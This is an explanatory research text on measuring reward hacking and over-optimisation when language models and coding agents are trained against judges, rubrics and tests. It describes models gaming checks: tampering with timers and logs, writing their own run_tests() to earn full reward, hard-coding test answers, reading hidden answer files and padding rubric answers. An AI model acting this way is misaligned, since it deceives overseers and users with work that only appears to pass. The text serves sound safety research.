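Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Using a different type of judge doesn't seem to help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors were correlated between language models and a cheaper kind of grading model, and remained so with each vendor's more expensive version. Hossain and colleagues did gain independent information by adding five weaker open models to a panel of six strong ones, which raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

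### A panel tested against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel to study over-optimisation in a judged arm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model acting as the verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their weighted share. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak verifier, and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

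A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what they call the exploitation rate: of the criteria for which the verifier had just started giving credit, the weighted share that all three judges rejected.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
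| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Exploitation rose similarly in two larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier. The strong verifier was wrong far less often, but its errors fell into the same categories in nearly the same proportions. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

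Mahmoud and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three judges reject it. That holds only if the unanimous rejections are correct. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human experts, the panel's unanimous rejections and the strong training verifier both scored about 80, and the weak verifier scored about 75. When the panel and the strong verifier disagree, it therefore isn't clear which is wrong. The rise under the weak verifier is more convincing than the absolute level of any rate, though each combination of settings had only one training run.

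Results on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, gave some outside support. With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, it rose until step 350 and then roughly held steady.

Mahmoud and colleagues then showed the same three panel judges pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were much longer and contained more factual errors. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

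A panel that uses the training rubric can therefore find a recording gap, where the verifier misapplies the rubric, but not a value gap, where the rubric itself is wrong. The HealthBench score didn't reveal the problem either, as it still had nearly all of its gain at the end of that run. About three quarters of the score's weight goes to what an answer should contain, so it may share the rubrics' bias. For the kernel agent, the equivalent mistake would be to re-time every kernel with a perfect clock on the company's unrepresentative inputs.

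One of their diagnostics needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely the same model would be to write those answers without it. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This does not contradict the proof about training records, because the diagnostic also uses the model's own understanding of what the rubric asks for. However, the diagnostic would not have revealed that the rubric was incomplete.

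### The objection that every check is a proxy

If hidden tests, panels and experts can all be wrong, the experimenter seems to have replaced one proxy with another. This is true, but the definition of over-optimisation asks much less of a check than perfection. Suppose the check reports $V(p) + e(p)$, where $e(p)$ is its average error at pressure *p*. The fall that it measures between two pressures is then

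$$\big[V(p) - V(q)\big] + \big[e(p) - e(q)\big]$$

A check that overrates every version of the agent by 5 points still measures the fall in performance correctly, because the error cancels. Random errors average out over a large enough sample. Errors that change as optimisation pressure rises are the dangerous ones. In the running example, the grounded arm's true score falls from 70 to 60. If the check overrates the agent by 2 points at the peak and by 12 at the end, it gives a score of 72 both times, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that grounding removed the Goodhart effect.

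Because the agent is not trained on the check, training does not directly select for behaviour that exploits the check's errors. Those errors grow only if the behaviour that earns the grounded reward also fools the check. This could easily happen if the hidden tests use the same faulty timing code as the visible ones, or if the judges read a log that the agent can edit. It could also happen if the judges tend to make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

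To look for such errors, the experimenter can have trusted experts grade a few hundred answers from the start of training and a few hundred from the end, then compare the check's error on each set. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small trusted set to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with experts on answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the models they had trained, so they could not tell whether the panel became less accurate during training. If the check and the experts diverge, the experimenter should rely on the experts' grades, although these are also a proxy for what happens to users.

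### Steps, compute and KL divergence

Training steps are the easiest measure of optimisation pressure, but a step can apply much more pressure in one arm than in another. Many training methods compare several answers to the same problem and learn from the differences in their scores. Suppose only 2% of the starting agent's kernels pass the tests, and the method draws 16 kernels per problem. In about 72% of cases, all 16 will fail and score zero, so the agent will learn nothing from them. A judge that marks kernels out of ten will give differing scores in nearly every group. After 100 steps, the judge arm may have had several times as much effective training as the test arm.

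Compute has a different drawback as a scale of optimisation pressure. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, so with equal budgets the arm using this stronger verifier would have trained for fewer steps. Comparing at equal budgets is right for a company deciding what to buy, but an arm may appear to avoid over-optimisation only because its budget ran out first.

For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for KL divergence is

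$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

We can derive it by ranking the agent's possible outputs by reward and letting *u* be an output's position on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of *n* samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, so this is also the factor by which selection makes that output more likely. Averaged over the selected output, the logarithm of this factor is $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/n$.

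The derivation assumes that no two outputs have the same reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In the paper's example, an agent outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 earns the reward. Even if selection made 1 certain, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula rises without limit as the developer draws more samples.

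This matters for grounded rewards because tests often produce ties. If 10% of an agent's kernels pass and the developer picks at random among those that do, the true divergence can never exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats:

| Samples, *n* | Formula (nats) | True divergence, pass/fail score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.30 |

A reward that also depends on speed distinguishes between passing kernels, so its true divergence lies between the two columns. An experimenter who used the formula for both arms at *n* = 1,000 would record 5.9 nats for each, although the true divergence of a pass/fail arm would be less than half that. The experimenter could then easily conclude that grounding had removed Goodhart effects when the pass/fail arm had only been under low optimisation pressure.

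Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so the experimenter has to estimate the divergence from samples. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare optimisation methods. An agent can change its style in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds divergence without adding pressure, while a small, well-aimed change can add pressure with little divergence.

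When Gao and colleagues plotted true value against the proxy score, best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike. Scores from a judge and a stopwatch have different units, but an experimenter can convert both to a *win rate*, which is how often the current agent's output beats the starting agent's under the arm's own reward. Beirami and colleagues showed that best-of-*n* can reach a win rate of at most *n*/(*n* + 1), so a trained agent with a win rate of 94% is under at least as much pressure, by this measure, as the best of 16 samples. Win rates become uninformative near 100%, and ties distort them.

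### Matching the two arms

Matching is fairly simple with best-of-n. For each problem, the experimenter draws one pool of kernels and selects from the same *n* kernels once with the judge and once with the stopwatch, so both arms have the same options. The experimenter then reports *n* and the true divergence of each arm. This method only works at low pressure, because a thousand samples reach at most 5.9 nats and the 40 nats of the running example would require more than 10<sup>17</sup>. A test at high pressure therefore needs reinforcement learning.

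In a training experiment, the arms should share the same starting agent, problems, number of samples per problem, learning rate and KL penalty, and differ only in the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their weak and strong verifiers. The experimenter saves each agent at regular intervals during training and estimates its divergence from the starting agent on a fixed set of problems. The experimenter then compares saved versions from each arm that have equal divergence, up to the highest divergence that both arms reached.

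Answer length can distort this comparison, because an answer's divergence is summed over its words and so grows as answers get longer. Answers to the medical questions became 4.1 times as long under the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. Reporting the divergence per word as well as per answer will show whether length explains a difference between the arms.

Comparing arms at equal divergence can also hide how rare a hack was at the start. It takes 4.6 nats to make a boast universal if it appears in one starting kernel in a hundred, but 13.8 nats for an attack on the timer that appears in one in a million. The grounded arm may therefore reach its turning point later on the KL scale merely because its hacks were rarer. This is still a delay by the definition above, but it could disappear if the starting agent already knew how to attack timers.

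KL divergence is the safest main scale for comparing two reinforcement-learning arms, with steps and win rates reported beside it. Suppose true value starts to fall at 12 nats in the judge arm and 28 nats in the grounded arm, but at about step 300 in both. Grounding has let the agent move further from its starting behaviour before true value falls, but it has not let the company train for any longer.

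## Reading the curve of true value against optimisation pressure

With an independent check and a scale of pressure, the experimenter can plot a curve for each arm of the experiment and fit a formula to it. The best-known formulas, published by Gao and colleagues in 2022, describe agents optimised against a learned judge, so they are a natural baseline for the judge arm, but a grounded arm may follow a different curve.

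### The formulas from 2022

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human opinion, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised agents against each proxy and plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting agent averaged zero and scaled them to have a variance of 1.

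One formula fitted best-of-n selection and another fitted reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast true value rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small divergences. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

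The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but this is the position of the maximum and not its height.) True value returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the divergence of the turning point. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

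$$d^* = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each parameter. Suppose the proxy score is true value plus random noise that has nothing to do with true value. Selecting high scores then partly selects lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, true value rises by only a fraction of the rise in the score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

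Noise of this kind makes $\alpha$ smaller but never makes true value fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of $\beta$ to optimisation producing answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where its scores are a poor guide to true value.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it fit data Gao and colleagues collected after choosing it. They chose it using data from up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), then ran an experiment with 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing the full curves, so its fit is weaker evidence.

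These smooth curves are averages over many questions. For a single question, the gold score can rise and fall erratically. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When they used a small proxy to select from 10 samples, the result was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Selecting from 100 samples gave a remark about tornadoes (−0.34), and selecting from 30,000 gave a sentence about potholes (0.55). The gold model therefore scored the sentence about potholes higher than the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

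### What later work confirmed and changed

True value can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of KL constraint, and measured true value by GPT-4's preferences. All three methods produced the rise and fall, although the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation under one of them.

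Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well, and that is essentially the best-of-n formula. The data therefore could not show which of the two formulas was right, and the two can give very different turning points. Suppose the true curve is $d(1 - 0.1d)$, and an experimenter with data up to 9 nats fits $d(0.9 - 0.182 \ln d)$. Over that range, true value rises to 2.1 and the curves never differ by more than about 0.05. Yet the true curve peaks at 25 nats and the fitted curve at about 2,700.

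The initial rise is on firmer ground. Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and also explained why true value should grow with the square root of the divergence. Suppose the true values of the starting agent's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality from information theory shows that, for any positive number $t$, a policy within $K$ nats of the starting agent can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ on average. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives

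$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

With scores scaled so that $\sigma = 1$, the initial slope in $d$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. If an experimenter fits the best-of-n formula and gets $\alpha = 3$, either the true values are far from normal or one of the measurements is wrong.

The same paper derives a second ceiling, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Once the divergence passes roughly that logarithm, further divergence cannot raise true value much and may lower it. Both this ceiling and the curve the paper fits are level, so the theory explains why improvement stops but does not predict how steep any fall will be. The second ceiling doesn't carry over directly to a stopwatch, which isn't trained on comparisons.

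### Matching hypotheses to shapes

The three hypotheses correspond to the following shapes in the grounded arm:

| Independent check | Recorded outcome | Fitted $\beta$ | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Rises | Indistinguishable from zero | Removal, up to the highest pressure tested |
| Rises, then falls later than in the judge arm | Rises | Positive, but smaller than the judge arm's | Delay |
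| Falls | Rises | Positive | Relocation, or a measurement that was wrong from the start |

The recorded outcome is the agent's own reward, so it should rise in every row. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores kept growing roughly in proportion to $d$ while gold scores began to fall.

The third shape alone cannot establish relocation, because any over-optimised arm looks like this after its turning point, including one that fits delay. Re-timing the kernels on the same test inputs, where the agent cannot interfere, helps show why the two lines have separated. If the re-timed speed-up has fallen too, the agent has probably tampered with the clock or the log. If the re-timed speed-up is still rising while users' programs get slower, the test inputs are unrepresentative. Establishing relocation also requires counting each kind of hack.

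An arm with a small $\beta$ can still produce worse results. If the judge arm follows $d(1 - 0.2d)$ and the grounded arm, which has a noisy clock, follows $0.4d$, grounding has removed the Goodhart effect. But the judge arm has the higher true value up to 9 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 22,000 samples. A company that only picks the best of 100 kernels would therefore get better kernels by keeping its judge.

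### Why a delay can look like removal

Suppose both arms use best-of-n selection with $\alpha = 1$, and that grounding halves $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1. The turning point moves from $d = 2.5$ to $d = 5$, or from 6.25 to 25 nats. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, converts these figures to samples:

| | Judge arm, $\beta = 0.2$ | Grounded arm, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
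| Turning point | 6.25 nats | 25 nats |
| Samples needed to reach it | about 1,400 | about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Highest true value | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| True value with 60,000 samples | 1.16 | 2.16, still rising |

No laboratory will draw 200 billion samples for each problem. An experiment that stops at 60,000 would show the judge arm just past its peak and the grounded arm still climbing, which is also what we would see if grounding had removed the Goodhart effect. With sampling, halving $\beta$ quadruples the divergence at the turning point, which raises the number of samples needed to reach it to roughly its fourth power. With reinforcement learning, the divergence at the turning point depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$, halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises that divergence from 7.4 nats to about 400.

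Even the judge arm's fall is easy to miss, because its true value at 60,000 samples is only 0.09 below the peak. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so true value falls by a fraction $f$ of its peak height when the divergence reaches $(1 + \sqrt{f})^2$ times its value at the turning point. A 10% fall in the judge arm requires 10.8 nats, or about 137,000 samples, almost a hundred times as many as at the turning point.

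It is not enough for an estimate of $\beta$ to be statistically indistinguishable from zero, because an experiment with very little data will satisfy that test. The experimenter should instead ask whether the largest plausible $\beta$ would put the turning point inside the tested range. In the best-of-n formula, the turning point lies beyond a limit of $D$ nats only if

$$\beta < \frac{\alpha}{2\sqrt{D}}$$

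With $\alpha = 1$ and a limit of 40 nats, $\beta$ must be below 0.079 for the turning point to lie beyond the limit. If the estimate is 0.04 with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.12, the result is undecided, because the interval includes zero but its upper end puts the turning point at 17 nats.

A pass/fail reward makes things worse. No fit over the 2.3 nats available when 10% of kernels pass can say much about $\beta$.

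### When reward rises and correctness falls

For pass/fail rewards, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives an exact condition for over-optimisation that doesn't depend on any fitted formula. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let $q$ be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. Its rate of change during training is

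$$(1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}$$

where a dot means change per unit of training time. The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers, and the second is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks. The paper's Proposition 3.1 states that there is a stretch of training over which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

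Suppose the tests accept 60% of kernels and 10% of those are hacks, so 54% of all kernels are correct. Further training raises acceptance to 70%. If the hacked share of accepted kernels is below about 23%, more kernels are correct than before. If it has reached 30%, only 49% of all kernels are correct, even though the reward has risen by 10 points. True value can therefore rise while the hacked share rises, so the experimenter needs both $p$ and $q$.

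The proposition assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. A clock that sometimes fails a good kernel breaks the second assumption. The proposition also replaces ordinary training with *gradient flow*, an idealised version in which the agent moves continuously in the direction of steepest improvement, without sampling noise, so the reward can never fall. Real training is noisier, but the expression for the rate of change is simple arithmetic and still applies whenever every correct answer passes.

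A second result in the paper is that the hacked share rises if learning to avoid rejected answers also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are, so this growth can reinforce itself and produce a bend much sharper than a parabola's.

The paper's equations also suggest when to look for the bend. With other things held fixed, $\dot{p}$ shrinks with the square of the share of answers still rejected, while $\dot{q}$ shrinks only in proportion to it. When the rejected share drops from 40% to 4%, $\dot{p}$ becomes 100 times smaller and $\dot{q}$ 10 times smaller. If hacks are still spreading at that stage, correctness is more likely to fall than it was earlier. An experimenter who stops when the reward levels off could therefore miss the fall.

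### What a plateau can mean

A flat curve of true value has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have reached a *task ceiling*, such as the rate at which the chip's memory can supply a kernel with data. The reward may be *saturated*, so further improvement earns nothing. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, for example, a kernel three times as fast as the reference already earns the maximum reward. Or true value may be close to its peak and about to decline.

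The third possibility is hard to exclude because a parabola is nearly flat around its peak. In the worked example, the grounded arm's true value peaks at 25 nats but stays within 4% of that maximum from 16 to 36 nats. With a noisy check, that whole range would look level.

A KL penalty can create a fourth kind of plateau. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early: the agent settled at some divergence, and the gold score at a given divergence was no better than without a penalty. The curve for such a run levels off when plotted against training steps but ends at the final divergence when plotted against divergence, which is a good reason to draw both graphs.

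An additional arm trained on the exact true reward can help to tell these explanations apart. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes an experiment with such an arm. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that determined the decision. The policies were small enough for a program to work out every valid reason, so the true quality of an explanation was known exactly. All the arms started from the same model, which scored 0.731, and trained for 150 steps:

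| Reward used in training | Final reward reported | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true score | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |

The exact arm shows that the same model could do much better than a true score of 0.714 with the same amount of training. Without that comparison, 0.714 might look like a task ceiling, because it is within measurement error of the starting point. The score barely moved because the reward was saturated. Nearly every explanation already contained the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. In the third arm, the model learned to cite extra features, which its reward did not penalise. One late explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision.

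If the exact arm had also stopped at about 0.72, a task ceiling would have been the most likely explanation, though a badly tuned training program could have the same effect. One exact run is not enough to settle this, because the two in this experiment finished 0.067 apart, several times the drop from 0.731 to 0.714. Only a longer run, not the exact arm, can show whether a plateau would turn into a decline after step 150.

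The kernel company has no exact reward, but it could train an extra arm on the most trustworthy measurement that is practical, such as running times on a large private collection of customers' programs. It would then need to grade that arm on other programs, because the measurement would no longer be an independent check on it. The company could also build a simplified version of the task that can be scored exactly, and use it to learn which plateaus its training methods tend to produce.

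### How rare, large errors change the shape

The curves so far have bent smoothly, but a curve's shape depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a high value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value rises, which makes extreme values far more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether the Goodhart effect is *weak*, meaning that further optimisation is useless for the true goal, or *strong*, meaning that it is harmful.

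*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the starting agent's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting agent. Suppose a fault in the timer gives one kernel in a billion a recorded speed-up of 1,000 or more. If training makes such kernels a million times more common, they make up only one in a thousand, but they raise the average recorded speed-up by at least 1. The divergence is about 0.013 nats. If speed-ups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require at least half a nat.

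A KL penalty therefore gives little protection against errors of this kind. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds. They also analyse selection, which means keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of true value, average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. In the best-of-n formula, by contrast, true value falls below its starting level and keeps falling.

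This matters for grounded rewards because a speed-up is a ratio, and a broken clock that shows almost no elapsed time can make it enormous. A judge that marks out of ten cannot make an error that large. Capping the reward, as Liu and colleagues did at a threefold speed-up, prevents the extreme case. But caps have drawbacks where the true outcome is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent that has no reason to care about very large gains or losses if its reward is capped in both directions.

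Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They tested two public reward models and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated, but found only text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by about 13 nats and average reward by about 0.02. Yet Gao and colleagues found a clear decline in true value with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value.

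They illustrate this with an example in which the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs with true values below −1 or above 1, but adds normal noise with a variance of 4 to the middling ones in between. The outputs with the highest scores are then mostly middling ones with large positive noise. By direct calculation, outputs that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, while those that score above 3 average only 0.34. The average is lower still for outputs that score above 4, then climbs slowly towards 1 as the threshold rises further. (The paper gives the limit as zero, which appears to be a slip.) An experimenter with a modest sample could therefore see a hump in the curve, even though the noise has light tails.

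Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this kind of dependence in more detail. Let true value have variance $a$, the error variance $b$, and let their covariance be $c$. If the two are jointly normal, then among outputs with a proxy score above a high threshold $m$, true value averages about

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, true value rises by 0.8 for each one-point increase in the threshold, but the correlation between score and true value among the selected outputs still shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign* because true value keeps rising. A falling correlation between the log and the independent check is therefore not evidence of over-optimisation.

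If the errors vary more than true value and are strongly negatively correlated with it, as with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the slope is −0.25 and optimisation lowers true value from the start. Under joint normality, the line is straight in both cases. A curve that rises and then falls must therefore come from something else, such as heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on true value differently at high scores than at low ones.

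Errors with lighter tails can reduce true value more than errors with heavier tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where true value is lowest. Average true value then falls towards its minimum in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where $b$ is now the *shape* of the error's tail, and a larger shape means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts true value to a quarter with a shape of 3 and to a sixteenth with a shape of 5. This is one artificial case, but it shows that an experimenter cannot predict the curve from the tail alone.

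A useful check before training is therefore to plot the error in each recorded speed-up against its true value for a few thousand of the starting agent's kernels. Large errors concentrated among poor kernels suggest an early turning point. A sample of that size will almost certainly miss one-in-a-billion timer faults, so the absence of such errors does not rule out a problem.

### Extrapolating past a break

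All of these fits assume that the process that shaped the curve at low pressure continues at high pressure. For a coding agent, that assumption could easily fail. Suppose one kernel in a million tampers with the timer, always gets the top score and is worth nothing to users. Also suppose that among the other kernels, best-of-n selection raises true value in a straight line, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

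| Samples | Divergence (nats) | Straight-line prediction | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.32 |
| 3,000,000 | 13.9 | 3.73 | 0.19 |

An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 samples would estimate $\beta$ as zero. More precise measurement at that pressure would not help, because the attack appears in only one selection in a thousand. True value peaks at about 51,000 samples and then collapses. The 60,000-sample test that confirmed the formula in 2022 would barely have detected the decline.

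In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account, the slope of true value changes abruptly each time the optimiser reaches a new face of the solid of possible policies, and the slope before the break can't be used to predict the slope after it. They also found that gradually worsening a proxy could make the optimised policy switch suddenly to a different endpoint. Two grounded rewards of nearly equal quality might therefore have very different curves of true value.

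Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their formulas. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers expected that more capable systems might do so and break the trends. Coding agents that replace timing functions are already much closer to deliberate manipulation than the models of 2022 were.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that every trained system differs somewhat from what its developers intended, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The timer example supports their second claim, since data gathered at lower optimisation pressure may give no sign of a break. Their third claim is more doubtful. It assumes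 that errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, but only experiments can show how often real errors meet them, and Karwowski and colleagues saw true value rise and then fall in only about a fifth of their artificial cases.

An experimenter can still use a fitted curve to forecast over a limited range. The safest procedure, which Gao and colleagues followed for best-of-n, is to fit the formula at low pressure, write down its prediction for a higher pressure, and then collect the data. A successful forecast supports the formula up to that higher pressure. If true value falls well below the forecast, the experimenter should inspect the outputs around the point where they diverge for a new kind of hack before fitting another formula to the whole curve, because a single smooth formula would average over two different processes.

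## Measuring when hacks appear and how many kinds are found

A curve of true value can show no problem until a hack is already common. An experimenter can get earlier and more specific evidence by recording when the agent first produces a hack, when hacking becomes its dominant behavior, and how many kinds of hack have appeared. A grounded reward could improve one of these quantities and leave the other two unchanged.

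### Three quantities that can move separately

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting agent's kernels tampers with the timer. If training has not yet changed that rate, an experimenter who samples 256 kernels per training step has an even chance of seeing the first hack within 27 steps, or within 7 steps when sampling 1,024. The *time to the first hack* therefore depends heavily on how much the experimenter samples, so it is better to count it in outputs (about 6,900 in both cases) than in steps.

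The *time until hacking dominates* depends on how fast a hack spreads during training once it has appeared. A hack that scores only slightly higher than honest work will spread slowly, and one that always gets the maximum score may spread very fast. The *number of distinct hacks* depends on how many faults the scorer has and how varied the agent's behaviour is. If an agent learns one very high-scoring attack on the timer, hacking could dominate early without a second kind of hack ever appearing.

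If grounding removes Goodhart effects, the first hack may still appear early, but hacking should never spread enough to lower true value. If grounding delays them, hacking should become dominant later in the grounded arm than in the judge arm. If grounding relocates them, tricks aimed at a judge should die out while attacks on the tests, the clock and the log appear and multiply.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid files containing the answers in text-based games, so that software could detect with certainty when a model read one. Three models each played 20 sequences of ten word games, remembering the earlier games in each sequence. They often played several games before their first hack, but after it they almost always hacked again. The models were not being trained, so they probably kept hacking because they remembered where the file was. In reinforcement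 learning, an agent usually starts each problem with no memory of earlier ones, and a hack spreads only if training reinforces it.

Errors in detection affect all three quantities. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built automatic detectors for agents that play video games and control simulated robots. On episodes labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of hacks, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. A missed hack delays the recorded first hack only a little if others soon follow. False alarms do more damage, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest kernels will raise two or three alarms in the first batch of 256, and nearly every run will seem to hack from the first step. A person should therefore confirm each apparent first hack.

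A threshold for dominance is less sensitive to single errors, but the experimenter has to choose it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure for rewards with a deliberately injected bias, in which onset requires both a gap between the biased reward and a clean one and visible use of the shortcut in high-scoring outputs. The researchers fixed 12 pairs of thresholds in advance, found the first step that satisfied each pair, and used the most common result as the onset. Fixing the thresholds early stops an experimenter from picking whichever ones show the longest delay.

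### SimHack

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides an unusually large set of data on when hacks appear. It covers 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming exercises. The runs used 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting model, problems, problem order and settings such as the learning rate. They produced more than 19.3 million attempted solutions and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

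The exercises contained deliberate loopholes. In 305 of the runs, the prompt named a function, `run_tests()`, that would evaluate the model's program, but did not show the function. The model could write its own version and earn full reward by passing it, even if the program failed the real tests. In the other 20 runs, the prompt included a few example tests, and the model could earn full reward by hard-coding their answers. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks.

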